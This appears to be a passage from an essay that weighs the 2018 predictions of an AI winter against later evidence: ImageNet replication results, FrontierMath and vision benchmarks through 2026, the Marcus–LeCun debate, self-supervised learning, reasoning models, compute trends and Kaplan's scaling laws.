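The following year, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues repeated the experiment on a larger scale in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They collected 10,000 new pictures from Flickr, the photo-sharing site that ImageNet's creators had used. Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new pictures. The accuracy of the best model on the original test fell from 83 per cent to 72 with one guess and from 96 to 90 with five, a loss equal to about five years of progress. The models' ranking again hardly changed, and each point gained on the old test corresponded to a gain of about 1.1 points on the new one.

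This time they also found something that moved the scores. ImageNet's creators had paid online workers to look at grids of pictures and pick out those that showed a particular object. Recht and colleagues did the same, with at least ten workers for each picture, and recorded how many of them picked it. Then they put together three versions of the test:

| How they chose the pictures | Average share of workers who picked each picture | Average change in accuracy from the original test |
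|---|---|---|
| To match the original test | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% of workers picked them | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Workers picked them most often | 93% | +2.1 points |

The pictures in all three versions came from the same source and had correct labels, yet average accuracy varied by about 14 points, roughly the gap between the weakest and strongest networks developed after AlexNet. Recht and colleagues concluded that the networks had trouble with slightly "harder" pictures, and that years of reusing the test probably had not caused the drop.

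The explanation isn't complete. Workers had picked the original test pictures 71 per cent of the time, slightly less often than the matched new ones, so by this measure the new test should have been no harder. Recht and colleagues called a difference between the two sets of pictures their "leading hypothesis", but they couldn't rule out a form of overfitting that had raised every model's published score by about the same amount. In that case, the improvement from one model to the next would still be real.

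Both studies support the reply from benchmarks, because they show that a decade of rising image scores reflected real progress. They also support the critics' complaint that deep learning is brittle. Recht and colleagues repeated the original procedure as faithfully as they could, without trying to fool the networks or test them in unfamiliar settings. A network that loses 11 points under those conditions would be worrying to use in a car.

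### What a higher score can show

When researchers choose the problems in advance, the result counts failures as well as successes, and a higher score shows that one system does better than another on that kind of problem. A series of impressive demonstrations can't do this. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes announcements of problems solved by AI as "a numerator without a denominator", since outsiders don't know how many other problems the systems tried.

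That is enough to answer premise 1, but it doesn't show that progress will continue. On ImageNet, for example, the best top-5 score rose by four points between 2013 and 2014, and assuming the same gain every year would have led to a forecast of 101 per cent for 2016. A method can also stop improving long before it reaches the maximum score on a test.

Forecasting further gains required knowing why scores had risen and whether the same cause could raise them again. Ruder at least offered a cause, arguing that the new way of pretraining networks suited almost every language task and could draw on practically unlimited text. Researchers later measured scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size, data and compute. The AI Index figures came with no such explanation, so on their own they could show that research hadn't stalled by 2019 but gave no basis for predicting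 whether it would stall by 2021.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

Since then, benchmarks have kept becoming too easy for the best models. The research organisation Epoch AI made one of the hardest, FrontierMath Tier 4, which originally contained 50 research-level problems written by professional mathematicians. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a single problem can take an expert weeks. In July 2025, Wolf reported in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* that the best model had scored 6.3 per cent and most leading models had scored zero. GPT-5 Pro later reached 13 per cent.

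Epoch AI has since published a revised version of Tier 4 with 43 problems, 41 of them private. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems. The Chinese technology site 量子位 (QbitAI), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), reported that Astra had also solved the last problem that no AI had managed before, and that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated. Tier 4 went from single-figure scores to saturation in 14 months, compared with the 20 months it took a system to pass SuperGLUE's human baseline.

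Overuse of the test data is less of a concern here than with CIFAR-10, because most researchers never see the private problems. However, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* discloses that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's development and has exclusive access to part of it. This might have helped OpenAI's models a little, but it can't explain most of the progress, since AI systems have also settled open problems whose answers nobody knew. Adamczewski and Bloom mention the unit distance conjecture, which one of OpenAI's systems disproved in May 2026.

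They have also made a much harder test from 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A model has a budget of $300 per problem to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. GPT-6 Astra, which had nearly perfect marks on another mathematics test, solved two of the problems (3 per cent), and the other four systems solved none. Someone who saw only the Tier 4 scores level off could easily conclude that models had stopped improving at mathematics, when in fact the test had become too easy for the latest ones. Piekniewski made much the same mistake with ImageNet.

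### Easy pictures in late 2026

The critics of 2018 have a stronger case on vision. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from leading companies on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

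The questions come in families of four close variants, so that Kelly and colleagues could measure reliability as well as ability. The five best models answered correctly 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8 per cent when they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and all the variants in a family. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers across the test. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text.

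The 73 per cent figure requires caution because Kelly and colleagues built the families from questions that at least one of five models had answered wrongly, so the test concentrates on known weak spots. The share also depends on how many of the questions involve pictures. But *HumanSightBench* (2026) supports the same conclusion, and it set out to establish that people could solve the tasks independently of how models did. It contains 2,876 short questions about things people can easily see, and models were consistently weak at them.

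This partly supports the critics. Piekniewski was right that solving ImageNet didn't mean solving vision, and a small change to an easy question can still make the best models fail, much as a new set of photographs did in 2019. But such failures are much rarer now, at least for the best models. These failures also haven't held back the rest of the field as premise 3 implied they would, since leading models still miscounted coffee mugs two months after GPT-6 Astra had nearly finished Tier 4.

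## The reply that better ways of learning were coming

Rising benchmark scores showed that research had not stalled, but not why progress would continue. Several leading deep learning researchers expected it to come from better training methods. They agreed with the critics that networks needed too many labelled examples and were poor at reasoning, but they blamed these weaknesses on the existing methods.

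### The quarrel of January 2018

The argument started with Marcus's paper. Thomas Dietterich called it disappointing in a tweet of 4 January 2018, reproduced in The Next Web's *That's not how any of this works*. He thought Marcus had barely mentioned successes such as translation and had played down others.

Marcus had described a network mostly as a mapping from inputs to outputs. Dietterich replied, in later tweets quoted by Synced, that deep learning "learns representations as well as mappings". He gave the example of a translation network, which reads a whole sentence, represents it in memory and generates the translation from that representation. He said this worked better than anything older, symbolic AI had produced.

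He also called deep learning "a new style of programming". The programmer assembles a network from reusable parts, and training fills in the details. Researchers were still inventing the parts, so later networks might do things that current ones couldn't. This was a good argument, although the parts he named didn't include attention, the one that mattered most over the next few years. Attention lets a network work out, for each word it processes, which other words are relevant. Google researchers had already built a design called the transformer around it in 2017.

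LeCun wrote that Dietterich was "exactly right" and suggested that Marcus had confused deep learning with supervised learning. He also said that Marcus's paper contained "exactly zero" valuable recommendations. That was harsh, because Marcus's first recommendation was unsupervised learning, the usual name at the time for learning without labels, and he credited LeCun with one form of it. Any such confusion would have been understandable, since LeCun had told IEEE Spectrum in 2015 that "what works in practice" was supervised learning, according to an excerpt in *What can a Deep Learning system do* (2015).

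Marcus answered later in January with an essay, *In defense of skepticism about deep learning*. He still saw deep learning as one tool among many and wanted to combine it with other techniques, including unsupervised learning and symbol manipulation. Both sides therefore agreed that the need for labeled data was a problem, but they disagreed about how much removing it would change.

LeCun's side of the argument goes roughly like this:

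1. The critics have described what goes wrong when networks learn from labelled examples.
2. Deep learning doesn't have to use labels.
3. Researchers are finding ways to train networks without labels, and these will give the networks a better grasp of the world.
4. The faults the critics found will therefore not stop deep learning's progress.

According to this reply, the weakness comes from a training method that researchers can replace. That contradicts premise 3 of the winter argument, that deep learning's other uses share the weakness seen in cars.

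Step 2 is true, but partly because LeCun defined deep learning so broadly. In a November 2018 tweet, reproduced in The Next Web's *World renowned AI experts duke it out on Twitter* (2018), he described it as "gradient-based learning of non-linear functions". That covers almost any network that improves by small corrections, so almost any later success would count as one for deep learning. He claimed only that deep learning would be "part of the solution", which Marcus could have accepted.

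Step 3 was a promise, since LeCun didn't yet have a method that worked on the problems he cared about. His slogan for it gave NYU's *"The Revolution Will Not be Supervised" Promises Facebook's Yann LeCun* its title. In a magazine article that pbokelly (2018) excerpted that November, he admitted that it wasn't clear which route would get deep learning past its difficulties. According to Synced, he, Hinton and Bengio had already agreed at a conference in Montreal in October 2017 that deep learning research was no longer on the fast track. So three of deep learning's most famous advocates had conceded something close to premise 1 before Marcus or Piekniewski wrote their forecasts.

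### How a network learns from a sentence without labels

The method that worked came from people who studied language. In October 2018 Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, described a network that Google had trained on ordinary text. Take the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the trophy is too big", adapted from an example that LeCun likes to use. Training works as follows:

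1. A program hides some of the words, about 15 per cent of them over the whole text. Suppose that here it hides only the second "trophy".
2. The network reads the words on both sides of the gap and gives every word it knows a probability of being the missing one. Suppose it gives "suitcase" 0.5 and "trophy" 0.2.
3. The program looks up the word it hid. It calculates the error as −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the right word. Here the error is −ln 0.2, or about 1.6.
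4. Back-propagation adjusts the connections to make "trophy" more probable. If its probability reached 0.8, the error would fall to about 0.2.
5. The program moves on to other sentences and repeats the process many millions of times.

This is ordinary training, except that nobody has to label the data, because the text contains the answers. LeCun said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2019 that he preferred the name "self-supervised" because the underlying algorithms were the same as in supervised learning. Two years earlier, Hinton had said he was "deeply suspicious" of back-propagation because it depended on labelled data, but BERT used back-propagation without labels.

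Grammar alone doesn't determine whether the missing word is "trophy" or "suitcase". A network that has learned something about sizes and what fits inside what will make fewer errors on sentences like this one, so training favours it. But training also favours any shallower trick that lowers the error, which is why people still argue about how much such networks understand.

BERT also learned to judge whether one sentence followed another. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) reports that later researchers dropped this task because it made little difference. After training on plain text, researchers could add a single output layer and adapt the network to a job such as answering questions, with a much smaller set of labelled examples. The method soon raised scores on many language benchmarks.

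In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which learned by predicting the next word. Such a network sees only the words that come before. Given "The", it has to predict "trophy", and given "The trophy", it has to predict "doesn't". By the end it has to prefer "big" to "small". The error for the whole sentence is the sum

−ln P(trophy | The) − ln P(doesn't | The trophy) − … − ln P(big | The trophy … is too),

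where P(trophy | The) means the probability of "trophy" after "The". The 13 words provide 12 predictions to learn from, while hiding 15 per cent of them provides about two.

A network trained to predict the next word can also write. It picks a likely next word, adds it to the text and predicts again. BERT isn't suited to this because it was trained to fill gaps using the words on both sides, and the chatbots of the 2020s were developed from next-word models instead. People can also write almost any task as text for the network to continue. The likely continuation of a question is an answer, and the likely continuation of a French sentence followed by "In English:" is a translation.

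### Where the training data came from

Piekniewski's fourth premise was that more compute would help only with vastly more data, and that only simulated games could supply it. Self-supervised learning disproves the part about data. *Medical Concept Normalization in a Low-Resource Setting* (2024) reports that BERT was trained on 800 million words from books and 2.5 billion from English Wikipedia. If a program hides 15 per cent of those words, one pass through the text provides about 500 million questions with known answers. AlexNet learned from roughly a million labelled pictures. Next-word prediction would produce more than three billion questions from the same text, and the web contains far more text.

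BERT appeared within five months of Piekniewski's first post. He was better placed than most people to foresee it, because he had proposed training systems to predict their own input. But he was thinking of a machine that predicts everything its sensors will pick up, rather than one that learns from books.

Marcus had a better objection in his January paper, where he considered a self-supervised network that predicts the next frame of a film and concluded that such systems would still be "data hungry". A person told once that a "schmister" is a sister between the ages of 10 and 21 can immediately say whether they have any. BERT needed billions of words to learn far less flexible skills. Marcus is still right that self-supervised networks learn inefficiently, but they could learn from text that cost almost nothing, so companies could afford to use a lot of it.

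He was wrong about what such wasteful learning could achieve. In the paper he asked how to fix a bicycle with a rope caught in its spokes, and wrote that "no training set will tell us that". Many cyclists have written about their repairs, and today's chatbots routinely answer such questions. He also wrote that deep learning had no way to learn an abstraction from a verbal definition. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 included examples of the model using made-up words correctly in sentences after being given their definitions.

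Marcus repeated the point in *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (Nautilus, December 2018). He thought deep learning had "no obvious way" of taking in basic facts like "dogs have noses", and that anyone who wanted machines to learn by reading Wikipedia should consider starting from symbols. Google had trained BERT, a deep learning model, on Wikipedia two months earlier. BERT was a long way from the understanding he had in mind, but training on text was by then an obvious way for deep learning to take in such facts.

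### LeCun's bet on video

LeCun had the right principle but expected it to succeed with video. He told Fridman that babies learn at eight or nine months, mostly by watching, that unsupported objects fall, and he wanted machines to learn the same way. The result would be a world model, a system that predicts what will happen next from the present state of the world and a possible action. With a good one, a machine could simulate different sequences of actions and choose the one that best served its goal. LeCun compared this to the first mountain in a range and said nobody knew whether there were 50 more behind it.

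In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google, LeCun said he had advocated self-supervised learning for many years but "did not expect that its success would be primarily in NLP". He had worked on predicting video for at least ten years and "wasn't particularly interested" in language. He thought a system that could handle video could handle everything, and he had not expected simple prediction to work so well on text.

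Video is harder to predict than text because it has too many possible continuations to list. In 2020 LeCun proposed using energy-based models to deal with this, according to The Batch's report on a conference panel, *Meeting of the Minds*. These models score how well a proposed frame fits the video so far, rather than producing the next frame, so several different futures can all get good scores.

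LeCun's current design, JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture), also avoids predicting pixels. An encoder turns each piece of video into a list of numbers that leaves out unpredictable details, such as the exact movement of every leaf on a tree. A second network uses these numbers to predict the numbers for the next piece. LeCun compares this to the gas law, which predicts pressure from temperature and volume and ignores the individual molecules. Training can fail if the encoder gives the same numbers for every video, because the second network then predicts them perfectly even though neither network has learned anything.

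Other researchers did find a way to predict pixels. A diffusion model learns to turn a noisy picture into a slightly cleaner one, and by repeating this many times it produces one sharp possible picture instead of a blurred average of all of them. Companies now sell video generators that use this method. LeCun doesn't think that producing realistic video amounts to understanding it, and the best models still fail on easy pictures in *Humanity's First Exam*, which suggests that he has a point. But no world model of the kind he favors has yet had an effect comparable to GPT-3's.

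### Proposals for reasoning

Bengio was more worried about reasoning. In his NeurIPS lecture, *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning*, Bengio (2019) told the leading machine learning conference that he did not think larger datasets, models and computers were enough. He borrowed a distinction from psychology between System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow, deliberate and able to plan. Deep learning had the abilities of System 1, but networks were not very good at putting familiar ideas together in new ways, as System 2 can. For example, a person trapped in a car can think of breaking the window with a headrest without ever having seen anyone do it.

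Bengio wanted to build System 2 out of neural networks. One idea was to use attention to pick a few items out of everything a network represents, and to reason about only those. This should work because a few facts are often enough for a prediction. For example, knowing that someone dropped a ball is enough to predict that it will fall, whatever else is in the room.

Another idea was to learn causes from how data changes when the world changes. Suppose a network has data on the altitude and temperature of many towns. It can store how common each altitude is and how temperature depends on altitude, or how common each temperature is and how altitude depends on temperature. If it then gets data from a more mountainous country, the first version has to relearn only how common each altitude is, because altitude affects temperature in the same way everywhere. The second has to relearn both parts.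 The version that adapts faster probably has cause and effect the right way round. Bengio had early results on small problems of this kind.

Bengio wanted much of what Marcus wanted, including the ability to manipulate variables and recombine pieces of knowledge. When Bengio told MIT Technology Review in 2018 that deep learning had to be extended to reasoning and causality, Marcus welcomed the statement and said he had been arguing the same thing since 2012. But Bengio wanted networks to learn these abilities, and he listed the faults of rule-based AI that he meant to avoid. LeCun went further, telling Fridman that logic with discrete symbols was "incompatible with learning". He favoured Hinton's old suggestion of replacing symbols with vectors, which are lists of numbers, and logic with continuous functions.

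Henry Kautz was happy to keep symbolic programs and combine them with neural networks. In the February 2020 lecture in which he described the three summers of AI, he classified the ways of doing this. In one, a symbolic program controls the process and calls a neural network when needed. AlphaGo, for example, used a search program to explore possible moves and neural networks to estimate which were promising. In another, which Kautz thought had the most potential, a neural network controls the process and calls a symbolic reasoner when needed.

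Hinton presented his own project at the same conference. His capsule networks were supposed to recognise an object from any angle, which ordinary image networks found hard. By November 2020, in an interview excerpted in Slashdot's *AI Godfather Geoff Hinton*, he was predicting more broadly that deep learning would be able to do everything, but that it would take "quite a few conceptual breakthroughs" and a massive increase in scale. He gave the transformer as an example of a breakthrough, and particularly wanted one that would let vectors "implement things like reason". One Slashdot reader complained that this meant deep learning would do everything once somebody found the breakthroughs that would let it. The complaint is fair, because Hinton's forecast had no deadline and didn't say what the breakthroughs would be, which made it about as hard to disprove as Piekniewski's.

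The proposals have had very different fates:

| Proposal | Main advocate | What had come of it by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning by predicting hidden or later data | LeCun | The basis of large language models |
| World models learned from video | LeCun | Still a research programme |
| Capsule networks | Hinton | Little used |
| Deliberate reasoning | Bengio | Common in language models, but without his mechanisms |
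| Networks that call symbolic programs | Kautz | Common in language models, as tool use |

### Did reasoning models prove Marcus and Bengio right?

Deliberate reasoning came from a further stage of training, which OpenAI made well known with its o1 model in September 2024. In this stage, a language model attempts a problem many times, writing out its working. Software checks the results, which is easy for code and mathematical proofs, and training then makes the successful attempts more likely. With tool use, the model writes a calculation or a search query, and other software runs it and adds the result to the text the model is reading.

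LeCun had explained in 2019 why something like this was necessary. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can take before it produces a word. He thought reasoning needed a working memory and a network that could repeatedly consult it and process what it found. A model that writes down its steps and reads them back has both. LeCun had expected the memory to require new ideas, but using the model's own written text as the memory worked quite well.

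One can read all this as a victory for the critics. Predicting the next word was not enough, so companies added a slow, deliberate stage much like Bengio's System 2. They also connected their models to calculators, databases and proof checkers, which are symbolic programs of the kind Marcus wanted to keep. Deep learning and symbols now "co-exist", as Marcus wrote in 2018 that they probably would. LeCun partly agrees with this account. He told Manyika that systems that generate many answers and select the best are "no longer pure LLMs" (large language models).

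Defenders of deep learning can reply that the reasoning still happens in a transformer, which learned it by small corrections, as LeCun's definition requires. Nobody wrote rules of inference into it. A mathematician who uses a calculator isn't a hybrid of person and machine, and a model that has learned when to call one is in much the same position. The builders of these models also didn't use Bengio's modules and causal graphs.

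I​n my view the reply is stronger against Marcus than against Bengio.

Bengio was right that System 2 would be an extension of deep learning, though other people found a simpler way to build it. Marcus had expected deep learning to handle perception and symbols to play a vital role in language and abstract reasoning, but networks now write fluently and find proofs, and perception is among their weakest points. The use of proof checkers does give Marcus some support. He had warned that a network's answers "often cannot be fully trusted", and mathematicians who want certainty have a symbolic program check them.

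### LeCun on language models in 2026

By 2026 LeCun was one of the best-known critics of the technology that had borne out his principle. He had left Meta, Facebook's parent company, in November 2025. In January 2026 he told the Financial Times that large language models were a dead end for superintelligence, according to Storyboard18's *Godfather of AI Yann LeCun tells tech industry* (2026). NYU's *AI Pioneer Yann LeCun Warns the Tech Industry* (2026) summarises a similar warning he gave the New York Times later that month. DT Next's *An AI pioneer warns the tech 'herd' is marching* reports his complaint that a "herd effect" in Silicon Valley left little room for other approaches. Marcus had said in January 2018 that his largest fear was a field stuck on "accessible but limited models".

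Marcus noticed early that LeCun's views on language models resembled his own. In *Some things @GaryMarcus might say*, written after the release of ChatGPT, he reprinted a series of LeCun's comments and said he would not disagree with a single word.

LeCun makes two main arguments. The first is that language models can't predict the consequences of actions in the physical world, so they can't plan safely there. The second is that companies improve the models by having experts write answers to more and more questions, but the supply of questions is endless, so there will always be some that nobody prepared the models for. This is very close to what the critics of 2018 said about edge cases. In April, Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reported his view that the industry's bet on language models reaching human-level intelligence was "complete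 BS". He thought that in five years, at the very best, researchers might be convinced that they were on a good path to it. His new company, AMI Labs, had just raised over $1 billion to develop world models.

LeCun may still be right about the physical world, where the evidence against language models is strongest. His second argument looks weaker now. Experts could not have prepared a model for the unit distance conjecture by writing out the answer, because nobody knew it, yet one of OpenAI's systems disproved the conjecture the month after the Brown lecture. LeCun could reply that the systems behind such results are not pure language models. But then his criticism applies to a kind of system that the leading companies have already moved beyond, and they could accuse him of mistaking one way of training a network for the whole technology, as he accused Marcus of doing in 2018.

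## The reply that deep learning improves with more compute

While LeCun, Bengio and Hinton hoped for new ideas, other researchers, especially at OpenAI, thought that existing methods would achieve much more if people trained larger networks with more compute. This reply contradicts premise 4 of the winter argument, that more compute will not fix deep learning's weaknesses. If premise 4 is false, premise 1 matters less, because a company whose research has slowed could speed it up by buying chips.

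### One graph, two readings

On 16 May 2018, twelve days before Piekniewski's first post, OpenAI published *AI and compute*, which estimates the compute used to train well-known AI systems. It measures compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day, or about 10^20 operations. Where a paper gave enough detail, OpenAI's researchers counted the operations directly. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by their speed, the days of training and a guess at the fraction of the chips' capacity used. AlexNet trained for five or six days on two graphics cards, which comes to about 0.006 petaflop/s-days. AlphaGo Zero, five years later, used 300,000 times as much.

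The compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months, roughly a tenfold increase each year. If it had doubled every two years, in line with Moore's law, it would have grown only sevenfold over the whole period. Better chips explained some of the difference, but most of it came from researchers learning to use more chips at once and becoming willing to pay for them.

OpenAI saw reason to prepare for systems "far outside today's capabilities" because more compute seemed to lead predictably to better performance, at least in many current domains, and there was room to buy more of it. The hardware for the largest training runs cost a few million dollars, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware.

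Piekniewski thought the graph showed "the exact opposite" of what OpenAI intended. AlexNet had about 60 million parameters, and he guessed that the largest networks now had at least 1,000 times as many. "Are these things 1000x as capable?" he asked. "Or even 100x as capable?" In image recognition they clearly weren't. By OpenAI's estimates, the Xception network used roughly 900 times as much compute as AlexNet, but he thought it was only slightly better than its rivals.

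Neither conclusion follows from the graph alone, because it shows how much compute researchers used but not how well their systems performed. OpenAI asserted the link to performance without giving data, and conceded that massive compute "sometimes just exposes the shortcomings of our current algorithms". Piekniewski based his link on ImageNet, where scores were already so high that no amount of compute could have raised them much. To settle the matter, someone had to compare networks that differed mainly in size, using a measure that still left plenty of room for improvement.

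OpenAI later extended the graph back to 1959 and found that the compute used for learning systems doubled about every two years until 2012, and that AI winters made little difference to it. But the graph leaves out expert systems, which attracted much of the money in the 1980s, so it is weak evidence of what happens when investors in large neural networks lose patience.

In July, Carey (2018) argued in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that this growth also could not last, because experiments would soon become too expensive. If the hardware for the largest run cost $5 million in 2018 and the cost rose tenfold every year, it would pass $1 trillion, the world's entire hardware budget, in a little over five years. Cheaper chips would delay this only briefly. OpenAI itself expected the trend to continue only for "several more years".

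### Ng, Sutton and Hinton on scale

In December 2016, Andrew Ng cited computing power as a reason not to expect an AI winter. He told MIT Technology Review that several hardware makers had shared their plans with him, and he was confident that faster machines were on the way. But faster machines prevent a winter only if networks keep improving with more compute, and the hardware makers' plans were not evidence that they would.

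In *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton (2019), a pioneer of training by trial and error, argued from the history of AI that general methods that make use of computation beat methods that build in human knowledge, "and by a large margin". The available compute hardly changes during a single project, he wrote, so the quickest way to improve a program is to add what its makers know about the problem. Over a slightly longer period, compute becomes far cheaper. The added knowledge doesn't benefit from the extra compute, and it often makes the program harder to combine with methods that do.

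Sutton gave four examples. In chess, the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to program human understanding of the game into computers. Computer Go followed the same course 20 years later, except that programs also learned by playing against themselves. In a speech recognition contest that DARPA sponsored in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers spent years designing ways to detect edges and simple shapes, then discarded them for deep learning.

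"The Bitter Lesson" doesn't mention AI winters or self-driving cars, but its argument is relevant to both. Marcus wanted to add symbols and rules to neural networks, and Sutton's argument implies that this would help for a while and then hinder progress. The same would be true of the hand-written rules that car companies were putting back into their systems in 2018.

The history is less one-sided than Sutton suggests. He acknowledges that modern image networks still use convolution, which looks for the same patterns in every part of a picture. Brooks replied within a week, in *A Better Lesson* (2019), that convolution was itself a product of human ingenuity and that Moore's law was slowing. Sutton's lesson also gives no timetable. By his account, Go programs took two decades longer than chess programs, and few investors in self-driving cars would wait that long.

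Hinton and LeCun disagreed about scale in their joint interview with Communications of the ACM in June 2019. Hinton said that deep learning "scales" and improves without extra programming. LeCun then agreed that the basic idea would last, but was frustrated when people asked whether making machines more intelligent was simply a matter of scaling current methods. He called for new paradigms.

Hinton and LeCun could both be right, since larger networks could be better, as Hinton said, and still not be good enough, as LeCun said. They disagreed about how far the improvement would go before it stopped being useful, and neither gave a figure.

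### Facebook's doubts about the cost

VentureBeat (2019) reported in July that Jérôme Pesenti, the vice president in charge of AI at Facebook, said the growing demand for compute was "keeping me up at night". He cited OpenAI's analysis and said that Facebook and Google were already reaching the most they could afford for one experiment. More compute still brought gains, but a tenfold increase every year was "just not possible".

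Pesenti went further that December, when Knight (2019) asked him about OpenAI's trend in an interview for Wired. He said that a leading experiment might now cost seven figures, but that "it's not going to go to nine or ten figures", because nobody could afford that. He concluded that "at some point we're going to hit the wall", and that in many ways the field already had.

Critics of AI seized on Pesenti's comment about the wall. Mind Matters' *Just a light frost—or AI winter?* cited it as evidence that the field was already cooling, along with a remark by Google's Blaise Agüera y Arcas at that month's NeurIPS conference. He compared deep learning researchers to "the dog who caught the car", because deep learning had quickly dealt with some old problems but did not seem well suited to many of the remaining ones. For Pesenti's view, Mind Matters relied on a second Wired article, which paraphrased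 him as saying that companies shouldn't expect to keep making progress just by building bigger systems.

The paraphrase left out the reason Pesenti had given Knight, which was that when people scale deep learning, "it tends to behave better" and can solve broader tasks. He therefore accepted the reply's central claim that deep learning improves with more compute, and doubted only that anyone could pay for it. Edward Grefenstette, also at Facebook, raised a more technical doubt a month later, telling the BBC that scale didn't suit every problem.

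Training costs rose quickly, as Pesenti expected, but they also reached the nine figures he had thought impossible. Sam Altman said that GPT-4, released in March 2023, had cost more than $100 million to train. Growth of tenfold a year from a few million dollars in 2019 would have put costs in the billions by then. Pesenti seems to have been thinking of research budgets. A trained model that millions of people pay to use is more like a factory, and large companies often spend $100 million on a factory.

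### The scaling law of January 2020

A month after Pesenti's interview, researchers at OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University published the kind of comparison that the 2018 graph had lacked. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained many transformers, ranging from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). They used about 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and recommended.

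They measured performance by the loss, which is the average prediction error over a test text. The error for each token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the right token. A loss of zero would mean that the network predicted every token correctly with complete certainty. Unlike ImageNet scores in 2018, the loss still had plenty of room to improve.

The loss turned out to follow a simple formula, or scaling law:

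*L* = (*N*c / *N*)^0.076

Here *L* is the loss and *N* is the number of parameters, excluding those that only represent the vocabulary and word positions. The constant *N*c, 8.8 × 10^13, depends on how one divides the text into tokens. The exponent, 0.076, determines how quickly the loss falls as the network grows. The formula applies when the network has ample data and trains for long enough.

Multiplying the number of parameters by ten multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or 0.84, a cut of 16 per cent. The cut is the same whether the network grows from one million parameters to ten million or from 100 million to a billion. Making the network 1,000 times larger multiplies the loss by 1,000^−0.076, or 0.59, a cut of 41 per cent. Kaplan and colleagues found similar laws for the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.095, and for compute used most efficiently, with an exponent of 0.050.

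| Increase | Cut in loss from more parameters | Cut in loss from more data | Cut in loss from more compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5% | 6% | 3% |
| 10 times | 16% | 20% | 11% |
| 100 times | 30% | 35% | 21% |
| 1,000 times | 41% | 48% | 29% |

The figures for parameters assume that data are not in short supply, and those for data assume a large enough network.

The shape of a transformer trained on text had little effect on its loss. A network with six wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Piekniewski had complained that engineers couldn't just scale up AlexNet and had to "fiddle with specific architectures" instead, but most such fiddling turned out to be unnecessary for these transformers.

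Kaplan and colleagues also tested their networks on other kinds of text, such as books and Wikipedia. The loss was higher on these by a roughly constant amount, but as the networks grew, it fell along with the loss on familiar text. Recht and colleagues had found something similar with photographs. Models lost accuracy on new pictures, but those that did better on the original pictures still did better on the new ones. Scale therefore improved performance on unfamiliar material, but it did not remove the drop in performance that worried Marcus.

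### Is a network 1,000 times larger 1,000 times as capable?

The scaling law gives an answer to Piekniewski's question, at least for text. It predicts a loss of 2.94 for a language network with AlexNet's 60 million parameters and 1.74 for one with 60 billion, although the larger network is 40 times the size of any that Kaplan and colleagues tested.

One can describe the difference in several ways:

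- The loss is 41 per cent lower.
- The typical probability of the right token rises from e^−2.94, or about 5 per cent, to e^−1.74, or about 18 per cent. That is an improvement of 3.3 times.
- The probability of getting a whole passage right is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a passage of 20 tokens, the larger network's probability is 3.3^20 times as high, or more than 20 billion times.

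The answer therefore depends on what one counts. If Piekniewski meant that the benefits grow much more slowly than the network does, he was right. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about the exponents, which are so small that each doubling lowers the loss by only a few per cent. Each further tenfold increase costs a company ten times as much as the last and brings a smaller absolute improvement.

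But diminishing returns aren't enough to support premise 4, which requires that extra compute bring almost no improvement. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend levelling off over the range they tested. They also suggested that a smooth fall in the loss could hide "seemingly qualitative changes in capability", much as steady economic growth can hide which inventions are behind it. They left open whether a lower loss would make networks better at useful tasks.

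Piekniewski had said that extra compute helps little without an order of magnitude more data. According to Kaplan and colleagues, a tenfold increase in compute is best spent on a network about five times larger, with only about twice the data. A thousandfold increase would need less than seven times the data. In 2022, however, researchers at DeepMind found that this was too little data, and that network size and the amount of data should grow at about the same rate. A thousandfold increase in compute then requires about 30 times the data, so Piekniewski was roughly right about the amount. But he was wrong to think that only simulated games could supply it, because text can be used without labels.

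The law also has to fail at some point. Nobody can predict every word that another person will write, so the loss can't fall to zero. Kaplan and colleagues noticed that two of their formulas contradicted each other at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days and a trillion parameters, where the loss predicted from compute would fall below the lowest loss that the amount of training data allowed. They conjectured that transformers might reach their best performance around there, though the estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. They thought that point was "still many orders of magnitude away". Four months later OpenAI announced GPT-3, which took about 3,600 petaflop/s-days to train. Someone who took the conjecture seriously in mid-2020 could have expected language models to stop improving after one or two more generations.

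### What GPT-3 added

With 175 billion parameters, GPT-3 was 117 times the size of GPT-2. The scaling law implies that, given enough data, its loss should be about 30 per cent lower than GPT-2's. It was unclear what that reduction would be useful for.

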